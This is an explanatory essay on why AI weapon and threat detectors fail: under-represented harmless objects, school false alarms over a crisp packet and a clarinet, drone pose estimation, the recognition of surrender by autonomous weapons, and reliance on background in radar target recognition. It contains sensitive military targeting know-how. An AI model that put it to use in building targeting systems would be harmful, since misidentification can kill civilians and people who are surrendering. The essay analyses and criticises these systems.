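The boxes that annotators draw around objects can also introduce errors. If an annotator fails to box a rifle, training treats it as background and the model becomes more likely to miss rifles. If the boxes around rifles also include arms and shoulders, the model can use these as partial evidence of a rifle. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) points out that when someone grips a gun with both hands, one hand often covers part of the gun. The area labeled "rifle" in a training picture may therefore show mostly hands.

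### The missing farmers

Armed forces keep most of their training images secret, so outsiders can't count how many show shovels. There are probably few, because drone crews film where they expect to find fighters, and analysts record what has military interest. They have no reason to save or label a clip of a farmer carrying a hoe. Builders with pipes and children with sticks are likely to be scarce for the same reason. This is an inference from how such archives are compiled, and some developers have considered the gap, since the Dismount Identification Friend or Foe programme had "confuser" objects such as farm tools.

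Public datasets also contain more images of weapons than of harmless objects, even though anyone can add to them, because people who build weapon detectors start by collecting images of weapons. The first Granada collection had 3,394 weapon images but only 134 of banknotes and 137 of purses.

A model that judges an object's length against the holder's body would have particular difficulty with children. A 60 cm toy spade is half the height of a 1.2 m child, just as a 0.9 m rifle is half the height of a 1.8 m man. If the training images contain only adults, the model may never have had to use a person's real size to distinguish a rifle from a spade.

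One remedy is to stage the missing scenes. But a model trained on footage like that of Boettcher and colleagues, in which actors play labourers and insurgents, could learn to tell them apart by the labourers' hard hats. The actors would need to swap clothes, places and objects until only the object reliably predicted the label.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Two false alarms from weapon detectors in American schools involved objects that people held like weapons. The detectors used civilian software and security cameras, which filmed from much closer than a military drone would. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that software of this type labels the objects in each video frame and sends images of possible guns to a person for review.

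On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a gun-detection system that the county's schools had installed in 2023, flagged a possible gun in the school's camera footage. According to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, judged that it appeared to show a firearm, and forwarded it to the school district with a short video.

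According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two district safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23. They pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, and found the empty packet.

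Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them police. The principal had opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the picture of the student's hand. Investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could miss the message cancelling the alert, and the principal told them this had happened. The software and the company's reviewer had both mistaken the object for a gun. The district's reviewers corrected them within two minutes, but the principal acted without seeing the correction.

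Accounts of what caused the false alert differ. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen said the image police showed him looked like a bag of crisps. In an interview quoted by Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025), he said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". The inspector general's report attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of his hand, and described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near hip or pocket level.

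These explanations are consistent with a model that has learned how people hold guns, as the first Granada detector had. They don't prove it, because people can't tell which pixels produced the score by looking at the picture. A direct test would be to run the same frames through the software twice, once with the packet edited out and once with the packet left in but the fingers moved.

The inspector general also found that the system showed no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes the finding. Leaving race out of a system's inputs does not guarantee equal error rates, because a camera may render a dark hand and the object in it with less contrast. Settling the question would require comparing false-positive rates for people with different skin tones under the same lighting.

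How often Omnilert is wrong depends on what counts as an error. According to The Banner, the county's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents this as 99% of alerts being false positives, but an alert for a toy gun may be reasonable even if it requires no police. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, the head of school security told The Banner that there had been no false positives, but also described contacting parents about toy weapons. The New Republic also quotes Omnilert's claim that the software distinguishes guns from phones and hand tools, which would mean its training includes hard negatives of some kind.

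Both the company and the superintendent said the system had worked as designed, since it was meant to flag possible threats for people to check. The district retrained its staff. Students have since sued the district, the police and Omnilert for false arrest and negligence, among other claims, and want the court to bar the system until training and protocols improve, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

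### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025 a similar system, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "being held in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The school went into lockdown and police searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told an officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student, who had a clarinet, hiding with others in the band room.

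The student had come to a themed dress-up day as a military character from a Christmas film. News 6, which obtained the police report, adds in *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) that he was wearing a tactical vest. He told the officer that he hadn't realised how he was holding his clarinet.

A clarinet is a dark tube about two-thirds of a metre long, so it has a good deal in common with a rifle barrel. The shouldered position and the costume would have added to the resemblance for any person or model that had mostly seen them with guns. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. For a clarinet, that number matters less than whether the training set also contained musical instruments, tripods and brooms held at the shoulder.

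The human check failed differently here than in Baltimore County, because ZeroEyes's reviewers confirmed the alert. The company employs reviewers with military or police experience, and its co-founder Sam Alaimo describes them as very good at identifying guns. Their experience is like a training set with many rifles and few clarinets, and software had already flagged the image as a gun. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer in that position, with seconds to decide, will lean towards calling it a weapon.

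Alaimo said, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," because sending police was better than not sending them. He said school and police officials want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt", which amounts to a deliberately low threshold. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended, and the principal's letter to families asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

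Treating the clarinet picture as a valid alert can be defended as a decision about when to call the police, but it would be a mistake as a training label. If ZeroEyes adds the picture to its training set as a harmless object, the clarinet becomes a hard negative, and the software should give the next one a lower score. If the company labels the picture a valid alert, it trains the software to repeat the result. Neither News 6 nor The Washington Post reports which ZeroEyes did.

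## Why can a raised hand be read as a threat?

The alert about the clarinet in Florida described a posture as well as an object. Software can learn to classify postures and movements, but it does this differently from classifying objects. A gesture is an arrangement of a person's limbs, and its meaning often depends on how that arrangement changes from one frame to the next, while an object such as a shovel keeps its shape.

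### From joints to a label

Many systems start with pose estimation, which finds a person's joints in an image. *FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) describes a version for drones flying at up to 40 m. A detector draws a bounding box around each person. The software cuts out the box, rescales it to fit 256 by 192 pixels and passes it to a second network. This network produces a heatmap for each of 17 points on the body, a grid of numbers showing how likely the point is to lie at each pixel. Training reduces the mean squared difference between these heatmaps and ones that peak where annotators marked the points. After training, the software takes the peak of each heatmap as the position of the point.

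The 17 points in the skeleton are the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. The hand has no points beyond the wrist, so the skeleton can't show whether it is open or holding something. The network places the wrist at the highest point of a heatmap. The heatmap has a highest point even when the person's body hides the wrist, and that point tends to be where wrists were in similar training images.

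Action recognition then assigns a class such as "waving" or "throwing". One design gives the angles between the limbs to a classifier. Another skips the skeleton and feeds a series of video frames to a network that learns movements from the pixels.

### What one frame leaves out

Suppose a single frame shows a man with his right elbow bent and his right hand beside his head. He may be waving, shielding his eyes from the sun, drawing back his arm to throw, or surrendering with the only arm he can lift. If his left hand is near his face too, he could be aiming a rifle or looking through binoculars. If a classifier uses only the positions of his joints, its label depends on which action was most common for this posture in its training data, as with the rifles and shovels.

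More frames of video help distinguish some raised-hand gestures. A waving hand goes back and forth, while a throw takes a fraction of a second and ends with the arm in front of the body. But the system can confirm a throw only once the object has left the hand, which is too late if the object is a grenade. A man aiming and a man shielding his eyes both hold still, so another second of video adds little unless the man moves or the camera resolves what he is holding. Recognising a surrender may depend on something that happened before the video began, such as the man dropping his weapon.

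### A raised arm seen from above

Drone cameras usually point down, which shortens an upright arm in the image. If the camera points d degrees below the horizontal and is far away compared with the size of a person, an arm of length L held straight up has an image length of L × cos d. The same arm held out horizontally, directly away from the camera, has an image length of L × sin d. In the image, both arms extend upwards from the shoulder. The table gives both image lengths for a 0.7 m arm at the example camera's 12 cm per pixel.

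| Camera angle below horizontal | Arm straight up | Arm pointing away from camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.70 m, 5.8 pixels | 0 |
| 30° | 0.61 m, 5.1 pixels | 0.35 m, 2.9 pixels |
| 45° | 0.49 m, 4.1 pixels | 0.49 m, 4.1 pixels |
| 60° | 0.35 m, 2.9 pixels | 0.61 m, 5.1 pixels |
| 90° | 0 | 0.70 m, 5.8 pixels |

At 45 degrees, a raised arm and an arm pointing away from the camera make the same four-pixel streak in the same direction. One man could be holding his hands up, and the other pointing a pistol at someone further off. Likewise, an arm stretched towards the camera looks like an arm hanging at the man's side. In a sharper picture, shading, shadows or the shape of the hand would usually separate these cases. From directly overhead, a raised arm shrinks to the width of the hand, which is less than a pixel, and is almost invisible against the head and shoulders.

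Small errors in locating the joints also matter more at this scale. A forearm about 25 cm long covers only two pixels, even when seen from the side. If the software places the wrist one pixel too far to the side, the forearm appears to turn by about 27 degrees, which is enough to make one posture look like another.

Farooq and colleagues consider pose estimation infeasible for tiny figures. They accept that their detector misses some distant people, since stable poses would be unlikely for them anyway. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, uses "tiny" for people 2 to 20 pixels in size, who are common in drone pictures of crowded beaches. At 500 m, a man 1.75 m tall is about 15 pixels high in the example camera's image, so a skeleton would be of little use. At 50 m, his raised arm would be about 41 pixels long at 45 degrees, and small quadcopters often fly that close.

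### How well drones recognise actions

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018) describes a drone system that drew press attention in 2018 for its claimed 94% accuracy at spotting violent people. For the study, 25 volunteers acted out punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling in front of a small drone at heights of 2 to 8 m. The software located 14 points on each body and computed the angles between the limbs. A classifier then labelled each person as neutral or as performing one of the five violent acts.

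The 94.1% accuracy was for images with one violent person, and it fell to 90.6% with two and 84.0% with five. Singh and colleagues suggest that the detector may have missed people in the more crowded images, or that the pose network misplaced their joints. The network placed about 95% of shoulders within five pixels of the marked position but only about 60% of wrists, and much of the information in a gesture comes from the wrists. Shooting had the lowest accuracy of the five acts, at 82%, which Singh and colleagues attribute to its similarity to strangling.

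The test was also easier than monitoring a real crowd. ITPro's *Scientists build drones capable of detecting violence in crowds* points out that the actors stood well apart and exaggerated their movements. Singh and colleagues divided the detected figures at random between training and testing, so the same volunteers probably appeared in both. They do not separately report how often the system labelled neutral people as violent, the error that would affect someone who was only waving.

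Researchers now work with far more varied data. The UAV-Human dataset has 22,476 clips of 119 people performing 155 actions in 45 settings, according to *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025). Its footage also comes from drones flying low, at 2 to 8 m. Farooq and colleagues tested ready-made pose models on its images, and the best scored 67.5 out of 100 for placing joints close to where annotators had marked them.

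In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the collection to test the effect of camera angle. They trained video models on clips in which the camera looked no more than 30 degrees down, then tested them on 3,100 new clips from those angles and 3,100 from steeper than 40 degrees. Both test sets had the same number of clips of each action. One of the stronger models named the action correctly in 66.45% of the shallow clips and 33.94% of the steep ones. Another fell from 68.45% to 25.45%. Xia and colleagues' correction for the problem reached 35.55% on the steep clips.

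Those scores are far above chance, which is under 1% with 155 classes. Angle may not explain all of the drop, since nearly a third of the steep clips came from extra footage, most of it shot with a different drone. Even so, the best system misclassified almost two in three steep clips, though the actions were staged and filmed from much closer than many military drones fly. A system with only a few classes could score much higher. Armed forces have published no comparable test of their own software.

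### Posture as a sign of a weapon

Some developers of weapon detectors deliberately use posture, because a hand can hide most of a pistol while the arms still show how the person is holding it. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* describes several approaches. Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2021) combined the handgun and the body's pose in one heatmap image. Salido and colleagues drew skeletons onto the training pictures. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues gave the body's keypoints to one network and the areas around the hands to another, then combined their decisions.

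Looking near the hands should remove some false positives, such as a dark wall bracket that nobody is holding, and help the detector find guns that are barely visible. But it also raises the score for anyone who stands like a shooter, as with the first Granada detector.

Combining the cues can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an object's appearance suggests even odds that it is a gun, and a certain posture is four times as common among people with guns as among people without them. If the two cues were independent, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. But if the appearance network had already relied on the grip, the posture would add little and the right answer would stay near 0.5. A combined model can learn to account for this overlap only from hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble threats, such as photographers and people pointing at birds.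 The posture cue can also cause the system to miss guns, since a man who carries a pistol loosely beside his leg doesn't look like a shooter.

### Recognising surrender

Mistaking a raised hand for an attack matters most when the person is surrendering. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone "hors de combat", or out of the fight. This includes anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection also applies when an attacker should have recognised that someone was out of the fight, so missing the signal isn't automatically an excuse.

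In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that machines would struggle to follow this rule. He accepts that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers, for example by finding a warm human shape next to a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Detecting that the soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands would be much harder. Surrender signals also vary between countries and kinds of unit. Sparrow therefore treats recognising surrender as recognising an intention to stop fighting and to let the other side know it.

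Fake surrenders make the task harder. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war. If a weapon did not attack anyone with raised hands, soldiers could put their hands up whenever it arrived and resume fighting once it had left. If its designers made it require more evidence of surrender, it would kill people who were genuinely surrendering. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could never recognize genuine surrender, but in 2015 he expected the difficulty to last for perhaps several decades.

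Wood (2026) replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law requires a person who is surrendering to express the intention clearly, by laying down arms and raising his hands, showing a white flag or calling out. The attacker doesn't have to read minds. These acts usually leave the person less able to fight, so a machine can look for the acts themselves. Wood thinks machines can recognise such patterns reliably, and that some weapons already do.

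Wood is persuasive on what Article 41 requires, and part of Sparrow's argument is out of date because software now routinely finds people and objects in moving video. Wood's claim of reliability has much weaker support. Wood cites a press report and a commentary on South Korean sentry guns that are said to recognise several signs of surrender, but gives no error rates. The sensor on a fixed gun near ground level would also have a view of raised arms at almost their full length, unlike one on a drone overhead. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more cautious, and places basic signs of surrender among recognition problems that range from easy to difficult. Its demonstration uses software to find the markings on a military hospital's tents and trucks, which are printed symbols of a known shape.

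### Agreed signals and longer observation

With a radio beacon, soldiers could surrender without the weapon having to recognise the position of their arms. Sparrow considers equipping all military units with a device that sends an internationally agreed surrender signal. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but doubts that every infantry unit would carry one, let alone insurgents. Soldiers can also lose their beacons or find them broken. The weapon would still have to recognise raised hands unless the law required a beacon and accepted no other way of surrendering.

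Some existing surrender signals are large enough to see from far away. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. Sparrow thinks a machine might recognise this, and suggests limiting autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is this visible. Infantry in a town or jungle would be the hardest case.

An agreed arm signal would be cheaper than a beacon, but drones can misread those too. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) tested a drone that takes commands from an authorised person's gestures. In flight, the software scored 0.777 for "forward" and 0.336 for "back" when it treated them as fixed poses. When it looked for movement instead, the scores were 0.000 and 0.008, even though the person was cooperating and the possible commands were known in advance. This was a single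 system with a timing defect in its motion method, but it shows that using more frames can make results worse if the software handles them badly.

The other common proposal is to watch for longer. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, from DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, divides surrender into an attempt, its processing by the other side and its completion. A drone that waits may see the man put down his weapon and follow instructions, which one frame can't show. Three independent looks, each with a 10% chance of missing the surrender, would all miss it only once in 1,000 times, but consecutive video frames aren't independent because they share the same angle and blur. The drone would therefore gain more by moving to one side than by collecting another hundred frames from above.

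In conflicts where fighters and civilians look alike, Wood suggests holding fire until a person commits a hostile act. This fits the legal rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and an uncrewed weapon can wait because there is no soldier inside it at risk. But the weapon must then recognise the hostile act. Wood reduces this mostly to whether the person is armed and where he is aiming, and calls both questions suitable for object recognition. The shovel and the foreshortened arm make these questions hard to answer. Elsewhere in the article, Wood imagines a drone that mistakes mops and brooms for rifles.

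Sparrow notes that requiring a human's permission to fire helps only if the weapon requests it before every attack, because a weapon that has failed to detect a surrender can't flag it for review. Requesting permission also requires a working radio link, and a main reason for building autonomous weapons is that they can operate without one. Sparrow therefore treats the time between launch and impact as important. A weapon that strikes soon after a person has looked at the target may not need to recognise surrender, but one that searches a wide area for hours may encounter people whom nobody has checked.

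### How people do at the same task

Russian soldiers have surrendered several times to Ukrainian machines operated by people. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russians who raised their hands to ground robots and drones in summer 2025 while the pilot sat miles away. The Ukrainian commander says nobody fired a shot and calls it the first capture of its kind, a claim that is hard to corroborate. In winter 2026, three more came out of a shelter with their hands up after small drones attacked, according to Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam*. Drone and robot operators watched them walk to Ukrainian lines.

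Ukraine also used remotely operated robots in a larger operation that, by Kyiv's account, led more than 250 Russians to surrender. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify the claim. The published video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, so people at the scene took charge of them at some point.

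These cases show that a person can recognise surrender through a camera, at least at close range and with time to watch. They can't be used to estimate how often surrender succeeds, because the Ukrainian military has good reason to publish videos of captures, and a failed attempt may leave no video that anyone wants to release.

Soldiers can also miss a surrender at close range. On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had got away from their captors. The men were shirtless, and one held a stick with a white cloth. According to the Israeli military, a soldier felt threatened, declared them terrorists and opened fire. Two died at once. The third fled into a building and called for help in Hebrew. A commander ordered the soldiers to hold fire, but they shot him when he came out. The military said the shooting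 broke its rules of engagement. The soldiers expected a trap and interpreted the men's behaviour as part of one, so a sharper image would probably not have saved them.

Sparrow acknowledges that people often fail to recognise surrender, and sets out three standards that a machine might have to meet: matching the actual record of soldiers, matching a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check, or coming close to perfection. He does not choose between them. Even the first standard requires knowing how often soldiers get it wrong, which is hard to measure because the best witnesses to a failed surrender, the people who attempted it, have usually been killed.

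## When does a model judge the background instead of the object?

A recognition model can label a shovel correctly from the background alone. If most of the shovels in its training images appeared in ploughed fields, the furrows predict the label almost as well as the blade does, and they are much easier to see from 500 metres. The model can then mislabel a shovel when someone carries it somewhere else.

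### Core and spurious features

In this example the blade is a core feature of shovels, and the furrows are a spurious one. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, define the difference by splitting each input into two parts and comparing the training data with the data the model meets afterwards:

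P_train(core part | class) = P_test(core part | class)

P_train(spurious part | class) ≠ P_test(spurious part | class)

P(a | b) is the probability of a given b. Shovels have blades wherever people use them, so the blade satisfies the equation. The probability of a shovel given furrows changes when the cameras move. By this definition, whether a cue is spurious depends on where the model is used. In a place where people carried shovels only in fields, a model could still rely on furrows and be right.

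Suppose a training set contains 1,000 images of rifles, 95% of them in scrubland, and 1,000 images of shovels, 95% of them in fields.

| | Scrubland | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Rifles | 950 | 50 |
| Shovels | 50 | 950 |

A model that uses only the ground labels everything in scrubland "rifle" and everything in a field "shovel". On 2,000 new images with the same proportions, it gets 1,900 right, or 95%. It mislabels every shovel in scrubland and every rifle in a field. If the test contained all four combinations in equal numbers, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

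Worst-group accuracy is a measure that exposes this. Engineers divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and background, and report the lowest accuracy:

Worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of (accuracy on group g)

The model above is 95% accurate on average but 0% accurate on one group, which includes cases like a man digging in scrubland.

A model that gives a score of 0.95 to whichever class usually appears on the kind of ground in the image has an average loss of only 0.20. As with the 950 rifles and 20 shovels, training therefore does little to correct it.

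Real models usually combine cues. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, restate a formula for the simplest case, a classifier that adds up one core and one spurious cue, both noisy:

Accuracy = Φ[(m1 ± τ·m2) / √(m1 + τ²·m2)]

Here m1 measures how clearly the core cue separates the classes, m2 does the same for the spurious cue, and τ is the weight on the spurious cue relative to the core cue. Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The plus sign applies where the cues agree and the minus sign where they disagree.

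Suppose a model could identify the object from its shape 84% of the time, and the type of ground equally often (m1 = m2 = 1). With a 95% link between ground and object, the weight on the ground that gives the highest training accuracy is about 0.76. The model is then right 92% of the time where ground and object agree, and 58% where they don't. If it ignored the ground, it would be right 84% of the time in both cases. Now suppose the camera moves back until shape alone gives the right answer only 69% of the time (m1 = 0.25). The best weight on the ground rises to 0.85, and accuracy on shovels in scrubland drops to 27%. The background has more influence when the object is blurrier, which is a problem for distant drones.

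### The network that learned the weather

In the best-known story about this failure, as the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told it in 2008, researchers trained a network for the US Army on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network then correctly classified another 100 photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on other pictures. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source.

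Gwern Branwen concludes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the story probably never happened. He and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years and found only writers citing each other. The versions he collected go back to 1992 and contradict one another. In some, the network distinguishes tanks from empty forest, and in others it distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones or real tanks from plywood copies. Depending on the version, it relies on clouds, the angle of the shadows, or differences between two rolls of film developed differently. The ending also varies, and in one version the network fails as soon as the researchers try it on new photographs.

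Branwen traces the story to a speculative question about early neural-network research that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. By his account, the researchers had assembled their images in a way that avoided the problem. Missing records can't prove that nothing of the kind ever happened, particularly in classified work. But the contradictions are typical of a story retold from memory, and Branwen recommends using documented cases instead, one of which also involves tanks.

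### Ten vehicles on grass

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes gathered along a flight path, by day or night and through cloud. In the late 1990s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released MSTAR, the set of images on which researchers have mainly tested SAR recognition ever since. It shows ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image has a resolution of 30 cm and shows one vehicle at its centre.

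In the standard MSTAR test, the radar looks down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that both sets show flat grassland. MSTAR covers three grasslands, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the public images come from a single location. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adds that all the images of one vehicle type were often recorded against the same background. The radar echo from grass varies with its height, density and moisture, so a patch of grass can reveal which vehicle is standing on it.

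Neural networks now score about 99% on this test. The two-degree change in angle barely alters a vehicle's appearance, the image contains no other objects, and the grass gives the network extra clues. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) reports that most researchers also leave out the decoy object that came with the dataset. Tests without the decoy don't measure whether a network would reject something that isn't a target.

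*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that two German-led studies by Schumacher and colleagues, in 2004 and 2005, showed that several recognition methods were exploiting the shared ground. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network. He blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a new network on the frames. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Blacking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels gave almost the same result, 74.9%. The clues must therefore extend well beyond the edge of the vehicle. They are unlikely to be traces of its radar shadow, because the larger square should cover most of the shadow.

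This experiment shows that the grass alone is enough for a high score, but it can't show how much an ordinary network depends on it, because Shaya's network had nothing else to learn from. Another network he trained on only the central 64 by 64 pixels reached 98.5%, so the vehicle and the ground right beside it are also enough.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images by blacking out parts of the test images. Shaya reports that its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% with the ground blacked out and to 27% with the vehicle blacked out. But a vehicle on a black background is unlike anything in the training set, which may account for part of the drop. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided black patches by replacing the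 ground around each vehicle with real radar images of other places, such as roads, trees and car parks. Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they did this to the test images.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of a network's decision comes from each part of the image. They divided every image into the vehicle (T), its shadow (S) and the surrounding ground (G), replaced one or more parts with noise, and recorded the network's raw number v for the correct class. The contribution of the ground, known as its Shapley value, is the average change in v from adding the ground, over every order in which the three parts could be added:

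φ(G) = ⅓[v(G) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(G,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the decision. The network with the highest test accuracy on MSTAR, 98.19%, also depended most on the ground, and the vehicle contributed only 27% of its decision. In another network, the vehicle's own contribution was negative for four of the ten classes, which means that replacing the vehicle with noise helped the network identify it.

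Li and colleagues also found that one of the cues was the brightness of a vehicle relative to its surroundings. This ratio differed between classes in much the same way in the training and test images. When they randomised it within a narrow range, the networks relied less on the ground, although the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

### When the scene changes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. A random offset keeps the vehicles away from the centre of the image. The best network scored 96.4% when training and test images came from the same scenes. When the researchers trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested in the other three scenes, that network scored 19.5%, and the ten networks they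 tried ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%.

Shaya ran his masking experiments on this dataset too. In the table, "vehicle region" means the area inside a square centred on the vehicle, and "surroundings" means the area outside it.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle region only | Surroundings only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 73.3% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
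| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

In the same scenes, a model could again score far above chance from the surroundings alone. The dataset assigns individual images to training or testing at random, so both sets contain views of the same parked vehicle and the ground it stands on, which probably contributes to the high score.

In new scenes the network was eight points more accurate without the surroundings than with them, so the background was causing some of its errors. This clearly shows that the network had learned a spurious feature, but it explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy had been 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes, and removing the background recovered eight of the 74 points lost. Some of the rest may come from ground left inside the square, since a typical vehicle fills only about a third of it. Liu and colleagues explain that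 buildings and trees also hide parts of the vehicles or mix their own echoes with those of the vehicles. Masking can't restore an echo that never reached the radar. Differences in sensor, season and region can also change an object's appearance.

A network that had already trained on about 180,000 radar images also relied on the background. With the vehicle removed, it scored four to six points higher than Shaya's ordinary network on both datasets, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. Shaya suggests that the network learned the texture of terrain from its earlier training, but he has not tested this.

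The viewing angle can also become a spurious feature. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types seen at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten types seen only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, it recognised those ten in 9.0% of images and mislabelled them as one of the other 30 in 89.5%. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees. The network had apparently learned that a steep view meant one of the 30. Similarly, if the steep drone footage in a training archive shows only armed men, the steep view itself could raise the score for "rifle".

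Milligan's *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (2026) reports a large drop in accuracy from much smaller changes. His network scored 93% on MSTAR but 41% on data he calls ATRNet-STAR, in which the vehicles are off-centre and rotated. His explanation is that networks trained on MSTAR can rely on the vehicle always being in the middle. This is plausible, but the 41% is hard to trust. He lists military vehicles and credits the data to an American report from 2020, whereas the ATRNet-STAR dataset that Liu and colleagues published contains only civilian vehicles. He also says he tested the same trained network on both datasets, yet four of the vehicles in his second set of results are missing from the first. Milligan describes the paper as work in progress, and the figure needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

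### Clothing, age, sex and skin colour

A person's appearance, like the background, can correlate with a label by accident. The risk is greatest for a class such as "combatant", which may have no core feature that a camera can record. A rifle has a barrel in every country, but whether someone is a combatant depends on what he is doing and whom he fights for. The US Army's scale for identifying people on foot leaves this out at every level. A model trained on the label can fit it only with what the images contain, such as clothing, height and build.

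Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 people "combatant", 950 of them men, and 1,000 people "civilian", half of them men. If sex is the only useful cue in the images, the model minimises its loss by giving every man a "combatant" score of 950/1,450, or 0.66, and every woman a score of 50/550, or 0.09. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels every man a combatant and every woman a civilian. Its average accuracy is 72.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it misclassifies all the civilian men and all the female combatants.

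The sensor determines which traits can have this effect. A thermal camera doesn't record skin colour, but it can show differences in height and outline. At 12 cm per pixel, a child 1.2 m tall is ten pixels high and a man is about 15, so height could stand in for age. A long robe changes a person's outline. A colour camera close to the ground would capture all of these traits, and skin colour could become a spurious feature if the fighters in the archive came from one population and the civilians from another. Poor contrast, which can make an object in a dark hand harder to see, would be a separate problem.

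Clothing is the most likely of these cues to mislead a weapon detector, because it covers many more pixels than the weapon does. Engineers can't simply train a model to ignore clothes, because uniforms are useful evidence in a war between regular armies. But military clothing doesn't indicate a weapon when a farmer wears an old army jacket, or when a student comes to school dressed as a soldier and carrying a clarinet.

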